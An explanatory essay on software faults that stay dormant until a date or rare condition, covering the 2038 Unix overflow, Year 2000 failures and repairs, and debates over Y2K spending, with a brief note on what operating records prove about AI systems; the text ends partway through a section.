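# Software failures that wait for a date or a rare condition, and what a clean operating record proves about AI systems

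## How a fault can stay hidden until a date or a rare state

A program can contain a mistake that does no harm for years because it matters only under a certain condition, such as a particular date, a counter that has climbed high enough, or an unusual mix of inputs. Software that worked the day before then stops working, although nobody has changed it. The most famous case is the Year 2000 problem, in which programs that stored only two digits of the year could not tell 2000 from 1900. The year-2038 problem is easier to follow step by step, and most of the machines that have it are still running normally.

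### The year-2038 problem

Unix is an operating system from around 1970 whose descendants and imitators include Linux, macOS and Android. It keeps time by counting the seconds since midnight, Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), on 1 January 1970, leaving out leap seconds. For decades programs stored that count as a signed 32-bit integer, which has 32 binary digits and can be negative or positive. In the usual arrangement the leftmost digit is worth −2³¹ and the other 31 are worth powers of two from 2³⁰ down to 1. The largest number that fits is therefore a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, which is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

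A day has 86,400 seconds, so the count can run for 24,855 days and 11,647 seconds. The 11,647 seconds equal 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds. The 68 years from the start of 1970 to the start of 2038 include 17 leap days and total 24,837 days, leaving 18 days. The count therefore reaches its maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038.

One second later the machine adds 1. The carry runs through all thirty-one 1s and leaves a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s, which stands for −2,147,483,648. Counted back from 1970, that gives 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901. Programmers call this an integer overflow. A rollover is a counter's return to zero, or to a negative number, when it passes its largest value. Nothing wears out beforehand. On 7 October 2026 the count stood at about 1.79 billion, 83% of the way to the limit, and the addition was still correct every second.

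Unix began counting time in whole seconds to fix an earlier limit. *Forward to the Past* (Umbelino, 2026) cites the first Unix manual, from 1971, when the system counted sixtieths of a second. That rate fills a 32-bit counter in roughly two and a half years, and programmers notice a limit that close. Counting in seconds moved the limit 68 years away, probably longer than the working life of any machine they had.

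Some programs have already reached the 2038 limit because they calculate future dates. The web server AOLserver set a timeout of one billion seconds on database requests that were never supposed to expire. From 01:27:28 UTC on 13 May 2006, adding a billion seconds to the current time gave a date beyond the limit, so the expiry dates came out in the past and the software crashed. Hackaday's *The Epochalypse* gives the example of software for 30-year mortgages, which has had to handle dates past the limit since January 2008.

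The standard fix is a 64-bit count, which lasts about 292 billion years. In the release notes for version 13 of its Linux distribution, Debian (2025) reported 64-bit time on every processor family except i386, the old 32-bit PC line it keeps for legacy software. It told users of 32-bit ARM machines to rebuild third-party programs and check them for silent data loss. Umbelino, of the security company Bitsight, surveyed internet time servers in January 2026. Of the roughly 200,000 that returned enough information to classify, almost 60% ran 32-bit operating systems. He grants that this indicates a risk and that only testing could confirm each fault.

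An easier repair keeps the 32 bits and changes how programs interpret them. If a program treats every count as falling on or after 1 January 1970, the bit pattern that would otherwise mean December 1901 means the second after the January 2038 limit. This extends the range to 7 February 2106, but the program can no longer represent dates before 1970. The database MariaDB adopted this approach for one of its date types in 2024. A program's pivot date is the reference date it uses to decide which century or counter cycle an ambiguous date belongs to. Moving the pivot date postpones the failure until a new limit is reached.

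### Faults, triggers and exposures

The TLS4B is an automatic gauge that monitors fuel storage tanks. According to *CVE-2025-55067 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the gauge's clock will reset to 13 December 1901 on 19 January 2038, which will disrupt logins, the display of past records and the termination of leak detection. The gauge's handling of time contains a latent fault, a defect that is present in a system but has not yet caused a failure. The trigger is the date, input, timing or state that turns a latent fault into a failure. Here the trigger is the second after 03:14:07 on 19 January 2038.

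In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for faults and failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They call a latent fault "dormant" and its trigger an "activation pattern". A triggered fault first produces an error, a wrong state inside the system, which may then lead to a failure. In the gauge, the mishandled rollover is the fault, the date 1901 in memory is the error, and the refused login is the failure. Many errors have no effect outside the system, so a fault can be triggered without anyone seeing anything go wrong. For example, a timer that only subtracts one clock reading from another can still give the correct answer of one second across the rollover if the subtraction also wraps around in 32 bits, because the two overflows cancel.

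An exposure is one occasion on which a system meets a given trigger, in use or in a test. Testers can create one before 2038 with a clock-advance test, which runs a system with its clock set to a future date to see how it behaves. *Themis*, a program for checking file systems, did this with ext2, an older Linux format for storing files. *Themis* (2026) reports that an ext2 disk with the smallest size of file record stored every date past its limit as the maximum value, 2,147,483,647, which represents 19 January 2038. Dates on such a disk stick there instead of jumping to 1901, so two systems with the same narrow field can fail in different ways.

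Attackers can also trigger a date fault without waiting for the date, by giving a machine the wrong time. Umbelino's team found in laboratory tests that false time signals, sent through GPS or the protocol that synchronises computer clocks, could crash systems and corrupt their logs. This is why the gauge's defect appears in a database of security vulnerabilities.

A system's operating record is the history of its use, including its running time, volume and known failures. If 5,000 gauges have each run for ten years without a clock failure, their operating record covers 50,000 gauge-years. Unless someone has tampered with a clock or tested one, that record contains no exposures to the 2038 trigger, and the same would be true with 5 million gauges.

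The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions a system meets, with how often each occurs. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommended that developers allocate testing according to this profile, so that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will have been tested most. This is a sensible way to find most faults, but it doesn't help with a condition that never occurs for 68 years and then applies to every reading of the clock. According to a National Academies volume, a description of the population to be studied must include "the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical", which for software means all possible scenarios of use. A profile built only from the gauges' own logs would miss 2038, so someone who knew the clock's arithmetic would have to add it.

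Common-cause failure is the failure of many copies or parts at once because they share one fault and meet one trigger. Avižienis and colleagues explain that engineers often run several identical channels in parallel, assuming that hardware parts fail independently, but that these copies do not help against a design fault that the same conditions trigger every time. For example, a spare gauge with the same software would lose the date at the same second as the first.

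Sources disagree about how alike the failures would look. Umbelino writes of a synchronised event across the planet with catastrophic potential. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Bug de l'an 2038* considers a simultaneous worldwide stop less credible than many scattered malfunctions, such as refused dates and unusable certificates. These views are closer than they sound, because the clocks that still have the fault would roll over at the same moment, but the effects would depend on what each program does with the date. Programs that look years ahead will have failed already.

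### Three kinds of trigger

The year 2038 is a calendar trigger. It depends only on the date, so it occurs at the same instant in every copy with a correct clock, regardless of the copy's age or how much work it has done. The week counter in GPS signals, which rolls over at fixed intervals, creates the same kind of trigger. A calendar trigger can also come from a number that is not a clock. Microsoft's Exchange mail server numbered its malware-filter updates by date, and on 1 January 2022 the number became 2,201,010,001, too large for a signed 32-bit integer. The 2021 numbers all began with 21 and were small enough to fit. Mail servers with the update stopped working properly until their operators turned off the malware filter or applied a fix.

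A running-time trigger depends on how long a machine has been on. For example, an unsigned 32-bit counter that starts at zero when the machine starts and adds one every millisecond rolls over after 2³² milliseconds, or about 49.7 days. Restarting the machine resets the counter. Machines that started on different days reach the limit on different days, so the first few failures may look unrelated. Regular restarts can also hide the fault. A thousand machines that each run for a year with monthly restarts build up a thousand machine-years without reaching the limit, though a single machine left on for 50 days would reach it.

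Other faults cause harm only when particular inputs, internal states or timings coincide. Avižienis and colleagues hold that most faults left in large and complex software after development are of this type, which they call elusive. One of their examples is heavy load, which can upset the timing and synchronisation between parts of a system. They contrast elusive faults with solid ones, whose triggers an engineer can reproduce at will. The 2038 fault is solid, because setting the clock forward triggers it every time. A tester can repeat the same request a thousand times without triggering an elusive fault.

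The type of trigger affects what an operating record can contain. Each additional hour of ordinary use gives a rare combination of conditions another chance to occur, so that hour's value as evidence is a matter of probability. Ordinary use before a calendar trigger's date provides no such evidence about that trigger, and it provides evidence about a running-time trigger only if the machines stay on long enough. A fault can also involve more than one type. AOLserver failed on a calendar date, but its default setting of a billion seconds determined which date, and the eventual workaround was to choose a smaller number.

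### What years without failure teach

When nothing has gone wrong for years, what has been learned?

Engineers treat operating records as evidence of reliability. Ferrell and Ferrell wrote *Software Service History Handbook* for the US Federal Aviation Administration about software's operating record, which aviation calls its service history. Umbelino notes that makers of aerospace and medical equipment still favour 32-bit designs, partly for their decades of proven reliability. This preference is reasonable, since those decades tested a great many things and a 32-bit processor can keep 64-bit time if its software allows. But it also puts new equipment with the old date limit into service.

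People also found the 2038 fault without first seeing a failure. In September 1999, the developers of Boa, a small web server for embedded devices, published a statement that their program was ready for the year 2000, but that 2038 was the boundary to worry about on 32-bit machines. They knew this from how the machines store dates, even though the clocks had worked perfectly until then. In January 2026, Umbelino still counted about 500,000 Boa servers reachable over the internet, and expects nearly all of them to have the fault.

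People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a growing body of work that would apply the methods of safety-critical industries, especially the safety case, to the most advanced AI systems. A safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for "a given application in a given operating environment". Past use could supply some of that evidence. A company that widens access to a model after months without a serious incident relies on the model's operating record, whether or not it writes the argument down.

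The answer for date fields is hard to apply to AI systems for two reasons. One trained model commonly serves a very large number of users, so all of them are exposed to any latent fault in it. Its behaviour also comes from training on data, not from code its developers wrote line by line. The Boa developers could work out the year of failure from the width of an integer, but nobody can yet read through a trained model and list the conditions under which it would behave differently, so developers rely more heavily on tests and the record of use.

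## Two-digit years and the Year 2000 repair work

The Year 2000 problem came from a habit of abbreviating dates, whereas the 2038 limit comes from the width of a binary number. Programs kept only the last two digits of a year and assumed the first two were 19, so 22 October 1965 became 102265, in an example the historian Zachary Loeb gives in Newsday. Dropping two digits saved space when data was stored on 80-column punched cards and memory was expensive. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the US Federal Reserve, as telling Congress in 1998 that nobody had expected them to last more than a few years. Martyn Thomas ran Deloitte's international Year 2000 services for several years in the 1990s, so he had both a close view of the problem and a commercial stake in it.

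The computer scientist Peter Neumann recalls that he and the other developers of Multics, an early operating system, foresaw the Year 2000 problem in 1965 and gave the system a clock that counted microseconds. In *Y2K Redux*, Neumann (2020) also lists date failures from before, during and after 2000.

### What goes wrong when 99 becomes 00

A program that stores years as two digits calculates the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but as 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. The program may then reject the negative age, or drop the minus sign and continue with 95. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and refused the parents a family subsidy. Two-digit years could also cause errors before 2000, because they don't distinguish people born a century apart. Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was born in 1888, and in 1992 she received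 an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because 92 − 88 = 4.

Interest calculations go wrong in the same way. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 at 5% simple interest on 1 January 1998 and the borrower repays it on 1 January 2000, owing $100 in interest. A program that uses two-digit years calculates a period of 00 − 98 = −98 years and interest of −$4,900, so the bank appears to owe the borrower money. If one date is stored in full as 2000 and the program reads the other as 1900, it calculates a gap of 100 years. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for one rental, which is 36,500 days at $2.50 a day. A man in Nevada who registered his car late got a bill for $378,426.25, which Neumann attributes to interest since 1900.

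The third case is sorting. Many files stored dates as year, month and day, because in that format numerical order is also date order. The last day of 1999 is 991231 and the next day is 000101, which sorts to the front of the file as the oldest record. A program that looks for the newest record will keep finding one from 1999. For this reason, an automated radio station in New Zealand replayed the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve every hour.

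When a two-digit year rolls over from 99 to 00, time appears to have run backwards to a program that compares clock readings. APNIC's *The last time* (2026) notes that this could make badly written software crash or loop forever. A crash is at least visible, but *Y2K* (ephektikoi, 2026), a first-hand account by a former programmer at British Columbia's health ministry, describes a worse case in which a system keeps running and produces wrong answers. These errors can pile up for weeks in denied claims and corrupted records.

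Some programs failed even though they did not store two-digit years. They counted years from 1900 and printed "19" in front of the count, which worked up to 99 but turned 2000 into 19100. The French weather service's maps showed that year on New Year's Day. In June 2026 a developer found a similar fault in the time software of BSD 2.11, an old version of Unix for the PDP-11 computers of the 1970s. Hardly anyone runs that system now. The title of Antipov (2026), *19126 год, PDP-11 и призрак Y2K*, includes the resulting year, "19" followed by the 126 years since 1900. *The Y2K Bug in BSD 2.11 That Survived 2000* (Hackaday, 2026) notes that searching for two-digit fields would have missed the fault.

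The second error was in the leap-year rule. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but century years must also be divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February and 2000 had one. Programmers who knew only the rule about 4 got 2000 right by luck. Those who also knew that century years are usually not leap years, but not that years divisible by 400 are, got it wrong. Their programs would reject 29 February 2000 and number every later day of the year one too low, so 1 March would be day 60 instead of day 61. Even with the correct rule, a program that read 00 as 1900 would miss the leap day, and it would put New Year's Day 2000 on a Monday instead of a Saturday.

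### Finding the systems and ranking them

The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1998), which audited US federal agencies for Congress, divided the repair work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Assessment began with an inventory, which turned out to be hard. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental IT directors from one large British group and found that none of them was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had made undocumented changes in private copies of the software and had since left. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The US air traffic control system had 23 million lines of code, which its administrator, Jane Garvey, described to NPR in 1998 as more daunting than she had anticipated, according to Michigan Public (2024).

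Software tools could scan code for dates, and they improved greatly. In 1996 consultants estimated a cost of $1 to $2 per line of business code, and the price eventually fell to a few pennies. But a tool can only find what looks like a date, and one date field on Neumann's list was named "Shirley". Jones (2000) wrote after the rollover, in *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages*, that there were still no proven methods for finding indirect dates.

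Few organisations had time to repair everything, so they had to decide which systems mattered most. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) gives federal agencies' own reports that, as of May 1998, only about 40% of their mission-critical systems could handle the change. Managers had to work out what would happen if a given system stopped, which was not always obvious from the system itself. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. The food company Kraft put all its industrial controllers on the critical list, because it would have to destroy any food whose cooking it could not monitor. Toronto abandoned its bus timetable service instead of paying to repair it.

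### Three ways to change the code

The most thorough change was expansion, which stores all four digits of the year. A ten-year-old's age in 2005 is then 2005 − 1995 = 10, and 20000101 sorts after 19991231. But every file, screen and program that handles the date has to change too, including those belonging to other companies. One bank switched to four-digit years and failed on 1 October 1999, when 10/01/1999 was cut to 0/01/1999. The longer year had presumably taken the space for the month's first digit, which did no harm until the month had two digits. For the same reason, Route Fifty's *Do not pass Go, do not collect 2000* (1999) recommended testing 10 October 2000, when some programs would have to fill in an eight-digit date for the first time.

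Windowing keeps two digits in the data and works out the century when the program needs it. With a window that starts at 1920, the program adds 2000 to any year from 00 to 19 and 1900 to any year from 20 to 99. For the same child, 05 becomes 2005, 95 becomes 1995, and the age is again 10. The original fault returns on the pivot date, here 1 January 2020, because the program reads 20 as 1920. Windowing was cheaper and easier to test than expansion, but programmers could easily overlook one of the many small changes it required. Connected systems also had to agree on the window. Neumann's list includes version 8.0 of the programming language Tcl, which read 00 to 38 as 2000 to 2038, so it would have read 30 as 2030, where the window above gives 1930.

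New Scientist reported in January 2020 that an estimated 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 used windowing. O'Gara (2020) repeats the figure without giving a method, so it is safer to read it as "most". The official definition of a successful repair allowed windowing. The British standards body BSI published four rules in January 1997, and the third required the century in any date to be explicit or to follow from unambiguous rules. A window that would run out in 20 years met that requirement, so a certificate of Year 2000 compliance did not guarantee that a system would handle dates correctly in 2020.

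Encapsulation leaves the program and its data alone and sets the clock back 28 years. Twenty-eight years normally contain seven leap days, so they last 28 × 365 + 7 = 10,227 days, or exactly 1,461 weeks, and every date falls on the same weekday as it did 28 years before. In 2005 the program's clock reads 1977, small pieces of code at its edges subtract 28 from incoming years and add 28 to outgoing ones, and the child's age is 77 − 67 = 10. Weekends and leap days follow the 28-year pattern, but Easter does not (12 April in 1998, 5 April in 2026). The pattern held across 2000 only because that year was a leap year, and it will break across 2100. The two-digit field still runs out on 1 January 2028, when the internal year reaches 2000.

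### Setting the clock forward

A repaired program had to pass ordinary tests, to show that the repair had not broken anything, and then tests with dates from the next century. GAO's testing guide of November 1998, as summarised by the IT Law Wiki, took agencies from tests of single units of software through integration and acceptance tests to end-to-end tests across whole chains of systems. For the future dates, testers could set the machine's clock forward or use a simulation tool that gave a false date to one program. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) describes simulation as much simpler. Testers also needed to age their data by moving its dates forward with the clock. Otherwise every unpaid invoice in the file would be overdue, and the program would be tested on unrealistic data.

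Tests that set clocks forward produced some of the clearest evidence of the period. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used to work out pay failed too. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility ran the same kind of test on the computers of a nuclear reactor, expecting them to run normally, but they could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At London's Millennium Dome, engineers set the clock to 23:55 on New Year's Eve. At midnight, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. None of the three systems had encountered the trigger in earlier use, and each test reproduced it within minutes or hours.

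Estimates of how common the fault was depend heavily on what was surveyed. Audits of 100,000 personal computers in the United Kingdom in 1998 found that 25% could not handle the rollover and 46% would need some intervention. This was usually because the battery-powered clock chip updated only a two-digit year, while the century was stored in a separate piece of memory, normally as 19. At start-up in 2000, such a machine could pass a date in 1900 to the operating system DOS, which accepted only 1980 to 2099 and fell back to a default date in 1980. (Thomas gives this as 1 April and Neumann lists a machine that went to 4 January. These appear to be the same date, 1-4-1980, read in British and American order.) Many of these machines needed the date set only once, but others could not be corrected that way. One widely used set of start-up software from 1994 and 1995 rejected any year after 1999,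 so the owner had to replace it or the computer.

Failure rates for embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment, were lower and more varied. A UK government report put the failure rate in tests at around 5% for embedded systems in general, around 15% in manufacturing, and between 50% and 80% for the more sophisticated ones. Kraft had to test 832 industrial controllers to find about three with a problem, 4% of the roughly 83 that did anything with dates. At the University of Saskatchewan, inspectors found that computers controlling the air and heat in research rooms would stop working, and the university's *Y2K at USask* records that the supplier fixed them in time.

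Testing for Year 2000 faults could itself cause failures. MC Press Online's *Don't Touch That System Date* warned that moving the clock forward could make passwords and software licences expire, and that moving it back could disrupt job schedulers and logs. It advised using a separate machine, but not everyone did or could. Neumann's list includes a Year 2000 test that cut off Fiji's telecommunications, another that released sewage in Los Angeles, and a check at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that crashed its monitoring systems.

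Jones judged, without giving data, that testing seldom found more than 95% of the faults in date and numeric fields, and often found fewer. Even at 95%, a company with 10,000 date faults would still have 500 after testing. Contingency plans were meant to deal with the faults that remained. In August 1998 GAO published a guide to keeping an agency's work going, and its *Y2K Computing Challenge*, published in October 1999, covered the date change itself. Backup systems alone were not enough, because they could fail too. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations, warned in 1999 that industrial controllers and their spares were open to common-cause failure, and at an air traffic centre in Cleveland the automatic backup to the main computers failed to activate after the date change. Plans that relied on people did better, since the programmers on duty that night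 could restart a machine or type in the right date.

### What failed in 1999 and 2000

The failures began well before midnight on 31 December 1999, because many programs work with future dates. Around 10% of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999, and Visa asked banks to temporarily stop issuing cards with an expiry year of 00. At the end of December 1999, terminals made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC began rejecting valid cards across Britain. They were programmed to look four working days ahead, so they had to handle dates in 2000 while it was still December. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

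Most of the failures recorded on 1 January were small and short. At 4 a.m., when nobody was flying, the systems that report runway visibility at British airfields found that their dates disagreed with their master computer's and shut down. Wind-shear warning systems failed at six US airports, including Denver and Chicago O'Hare, and technicians had all of them working again in just over two hours. Loeb counts hundreds of incidents, which is certainly an undercount, since a company that quietly restarted its billing system had no reason to tell anyone. The severity of some published cases is also unclear. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. Loeb writes only of "problems" at more than a dozen nuclear plants, and Neumann's entry for that week reads "nuclear-power glitches". The milder descriptions seem more likely to be right.

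The most harmful failure went unnoticed at first. Nine British hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to help estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with her age. From January 2000 it calculated the women's dates of birth incorrectly. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some in the high-risk group were wrongly told they needed no further tests. Neumann's list records four affected pregnancies that the tests missed. The fault was discovered when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Thomas writes that the system had worked perfectly for the previous decade, and its operators would presumably have said it was still doing so in the first months of 2000. Its operating record showed no failures because nobody was checking the results against the births.

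Several failures came from the repairs. At midnight GMT a mistaken fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The correction left only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. An upgrade for 2000 at London Electricity left 2,000 customers without power for days. Berlin's fire service had trouble with its dispatching system. Neumann's sources eventually traced the trouble to a Year 2000 fix that handled leading zeros differently from other software.

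This was a mild result compared with what people had feared. The repairs may explain that, or the danger may have been smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on it implied. Failures continued after the first week. Norwegian trains halted on 31 December 2000, the 366th day of a year that some programs expected to have 365, though Neumann's list gives no cause. More systems failed the next day. 7-Eleven shops could not process credit cards, and the repair to Neumann's own email system, in his words "a short-sighted temporary fix", stopped working.

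### Repairs with an expiry date

The window that starts at 1920 ran out on 1 January 2020. In Hamburg, that day's tickets were not valid until 2040, and 95 of the 120 trains of one type were still out of service on 2 January. Neumann attributes these failures to windowing. He also lists the 14,000 parking meters in New York that stopped taking cards, but the evidence for that case is weaker. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, points out that card payments stopped on 2 January, a day later than a century error should have struck. The city said that the payment software "was configured to end on January 1, 2020", which could describe a deliberate expiry date that somebody forgot to extend, a fault that looks the same from outside as a century error. Malik (2020) names Splunk, which makes software for searching machine logs, among the companies that had trouble that month.

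If most repairs had used windows ending in 2019, one might have expected far more failures than these. There were probably fewer because repair teams chose different pivot dates and many of the old systems were gone by then. The first reason is less comforting because a window starting at 1930 or 1950 works normally until 2030 or 2050, and Thomas notes that no one knows how many systems have windows that are yet to end.

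Encapsulation postpones the date on which a system fails, and in 2026 one encapsulated system was approaching that date. TwistedSifter's *The Ghost in the System* (2026) reproduces an anonymous post by an IT worker at a small regional hospital chain, whose laboratory system dates from the late 1980s. The vendor had moved the system to Linux in the late 1990s and not recompiled it since. While investigating another problem, the worker entered a test order dated ten years ahead, so as not to confuse it with a real one, and the system rejected it. An order for 2030 also failed, but one for 2027 worked. By trying dates in between, the worker found that orders failed from 1 January 2028.

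The machine's clock read 1998. Setting it to 2026 stopped all orders, including the ones that had worked that morning. With the clock at 1980, an order reached the patient-record system with the year 2008. With the clock at 1999, the order arrived with the year 2027, and at 2000 it failed. By then the vendor was one elderly programmer, who had written most of the code. She read the code and confirmed that her former colleagues had set the clock back 28 years because switching to four-digit years would have cost too much. She changed the offset to 56, which set the clock to 1970.

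This is a single account, with no hospital or vendor named, and nothing in it supports the "multi-million dollar" crisis in TwistedSifter's headline. The dates are consistent, though, including the match between the 1998 and 2026 calendars. For 26 years the system had handled laboratory orders, which are nearly always for the next few days, so daily use never reached the limit. Without changes, it would have worked until the last day of 2027, or until somebody booked a test for 2028.

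The new offset moves the limit to 1 January 2056 (IlSoftware.it, 2026), but it may cause problems with older dates. A two-digit field covers 100 years, which are 1928 to 2027 with an offset of 28 and 1956 to 2055 with an offset of 56. If the system shifts birth dates the way it shifts order dates, it can no longer store the birth dates of patients over 70. Old orders would also need converting, because one stored as 97 meant 2025 before the change and would mean 2053 after it. The worker mentions neither problem, and the programmer may have dealt with both.

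By coincidence, the MPE/iX operating system for Hewlett-Packard's HP 3000 business computers also runs out of dates at the end of 2027. It stores a date in 16 bits, with nine for the day of the year and seven for the number of years since 1900. Seven bits can count only to 127, so the last year is 2027. According to Beechglen's *HP 3000 Communicator 2028*, the system date then becomes 1 January 1900, and the system may keep running with it. Beechglen sells a fix, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Beechglen's *MPE/iX Release 7.5 Patch Revision 2028* describes patches that extend the calendar to the end of 2037, nineteen days before the Unix limit.

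### A date inside a larger number

The failure of Microsoft's Exchange mail server on 1 January 2022 involved a two-digit year, though it had nothing to do with a repair. Each update number consisted of a two-digit year, the month, the day and a four-digit serial, and its field could hold no value above 2,147,483,647. Numbers for every date in 2021 fit, but those for 2022 were too large. The software had therefore worked for years before it failed. With a four-digit year, the number would have had twelve digits and been too large on any date, so the first test would have exposed the mistake.

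Microsoft called the Exchange fault a "latent date issue". Its *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) explains that the malware scanner crashed during a version check because it could not convert "2201010001", which left email in the queue. Before Microsoft had a fix, Wesselius's *The FIP-FS Scan Process failed initialisation* (2022) advised administrators to switch off malware scanning. Those who did got the mail moving but lost the protection. A clock-advance test on a customer's server would probably have missed the fault, because the date came from the update file, not the server's clock. The test would have needed an update with a 2022 number, and customers had none until Microsoft sent the one that caused the crash.

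## Did the Year 2000 repairs prevent failures? Comparing countries and firms

In the first days of January 2000, some of the people who had paid for the repairs began to ask whether they had needed them. Countries and small firms that had done much less seemed to have started the year about as well as the United States and Britain. If the repairs had prevented serious failures, those who did less should have fared worse. The rollover offers a natural comparison because every country reached the same date within about a day, after very different amounts of repair. But the result is hard to interpret because nobody designed the rollover as an experiment.

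### What the repairs cost

John Koskinen, who led the US government's Year 2000 work, said on 1 January 2000 that governments and companies had spent $200 billion worldwide, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate's special committee on the problem, cites several higher estimates. The market research firm International Data Corporation estimated $320 billion worldwide and $134 billion in the United States. The consultancy Gartner put US spending at $150 billion to $225 billion, and a Newsweek journalist put the world total at $500 billion.

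Organisations had no common way to calculate these costs. Many counted lines of program code and multiplied by a price, often one dollar a line. That would overstate the cost for anyone who started late, since the price had fallen to a few pennies by then. The total also depends on what counts as a repair. The US Commerce Department noted that some firms had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway. Estimates of the US share of world spending range from half, in Koskinen's figures, to one-fifth, in *When does the new millennium begin?*, a press report from shortly after the rollover.

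The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to adjust Y2K spending for the size of each country. Thomas quotes its calculation, which used IDC's estimates for 1999. These were $34 billion for the United States, $2.5 billion for Italy and $100 million for Venezuela. The Center divided these figures by the number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for the number of digital systems, and got $195, $97 and $38 per line. The United States outspent Italy by nearly 14 to 1 in total but only 2 to 1 per line. So Italy, often cited as a rich country that did little, had done quite a lot.

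IDC also produced the best-known estimate of waste, about $70 billion worldwide. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* breaks this into $40 billion to $50 billion on repair work, $19.9 billion on contingency planning and $6.5 billion on pay for extra staff over New Year. The US share was $31 billion to $41 billion. IDC's John Gantz called the excess spending on planning and repairs a "hype tax".

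IDC based these figures on a survey of 10,000 organisations in 17 countries, statistics on how computerised 52 countries were, and its analysts' views of what had happened in more than 40 countries, according to Barton, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*. It judged US spending against other countries' spending and problems. This assumes that the countries that spent less show how much was necessary, which is the point in dispute. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, objected that IDC was comparing his country, Britain and the United States with places such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. If IDC was right about both the total and the waste, more than three-quarters of the money was still well spent.

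Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who worked on several Year 2000 committees, gave a weaker reply. *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) reports his argument that about 25% of all computing projects deliver nothing, so even $41 billion of American waste was below the normal rate. But he was comparing American waste with worldwide spending. The $41 billion is 31% of IDC's own figure for US spending.

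### The case that the danger was small

The economist John Quiggin made the sceptical case in 1999 and restated it 25 years later in *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?* He belonged to a small group, nicknamed the Pollyannas, who accepted that critical systems which need exact timing had to be repaired in advance. For everything else they recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing a program only after it goes wrong, as people do with most bugs. Quiggin sat on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports, and the official advice it received included checking the microwave ovens.

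His first argument concerns 1999. Programs that work with future dates should have met the year 2000 early, and he recalls Gartner expecting about 30% of failures before the year began. As 1999 passed without serious incidents, the Pollyannas predicted a quiet rollover, even for schools, businesses and whole countries that had done almost nothing. They deserve credit for predicting this before anyone knew the outcome. But the quiet of 1999 was evidence mainly about programs that work with future dates. A program that only reads today's date from a clock would not meet the year 2000 until midnight on 31 December, unless somebody tested it. The programs that worked with the most distant dates also needed repair first. Visa, for example, had been pressing banks for well over a year about cards that expired in 2000.

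The second argument is that countries thought to be badly prepared also avoided disaster. Members of Congress had singled out China, Russia and Italy as likely to suffer most, according to Nextgov. In August 1999 the US embassy in Moscow reported that Russia's defence ministry, short of time, had decided not to have programmers examine every line of code. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a press report from January 2000, says Paraguay's coordinator had expected so much disruption that the government would have to declare martial law. In Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited*, published before the rollover, an analyst called it "ridiculous" that Italy and Spain could suddenly be ready when the United States had needed five or six years. None of these countries had a disaster, and neither did South Korea, another common example.

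The Senate committee defended the spending, but its figures on embedded chips help the sceptics. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. After testing in the last quarter of 1999, they expected 0.001% to fail. Quiggin traces the worst fears, of a general collapse of technological society, to these chips. Anyone who still believed the early figure in December 1999 was preparing for a danger that the tests had largely ruled out.

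Some forecasts were also high because forecasters wanted action. Thomas, who sold Year 2000 services, concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, both to make sales and to get the work started. Umpleby, a management researcher who studied the episode, describes the manager of a large British project who privately expected small effects but didn't tell his directors because he needed their support for the changes. The gap between predictions and outcomes is therefore a poor measure of what the repairs prevented. In any case, the US government had forecast only scattered outages at home and no failures affecting entire nations, as Koskinen said in a January 2000 interview reproduced by the Co-Intelligence Institute. Both he and Quiggin expected a quiet New Year, so the fact that it was quiet doesn't show which of them was right.

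### Why places that did less got through

The Senate committee had expected a good result at home but found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It and others offered explanations, some stronger than others.

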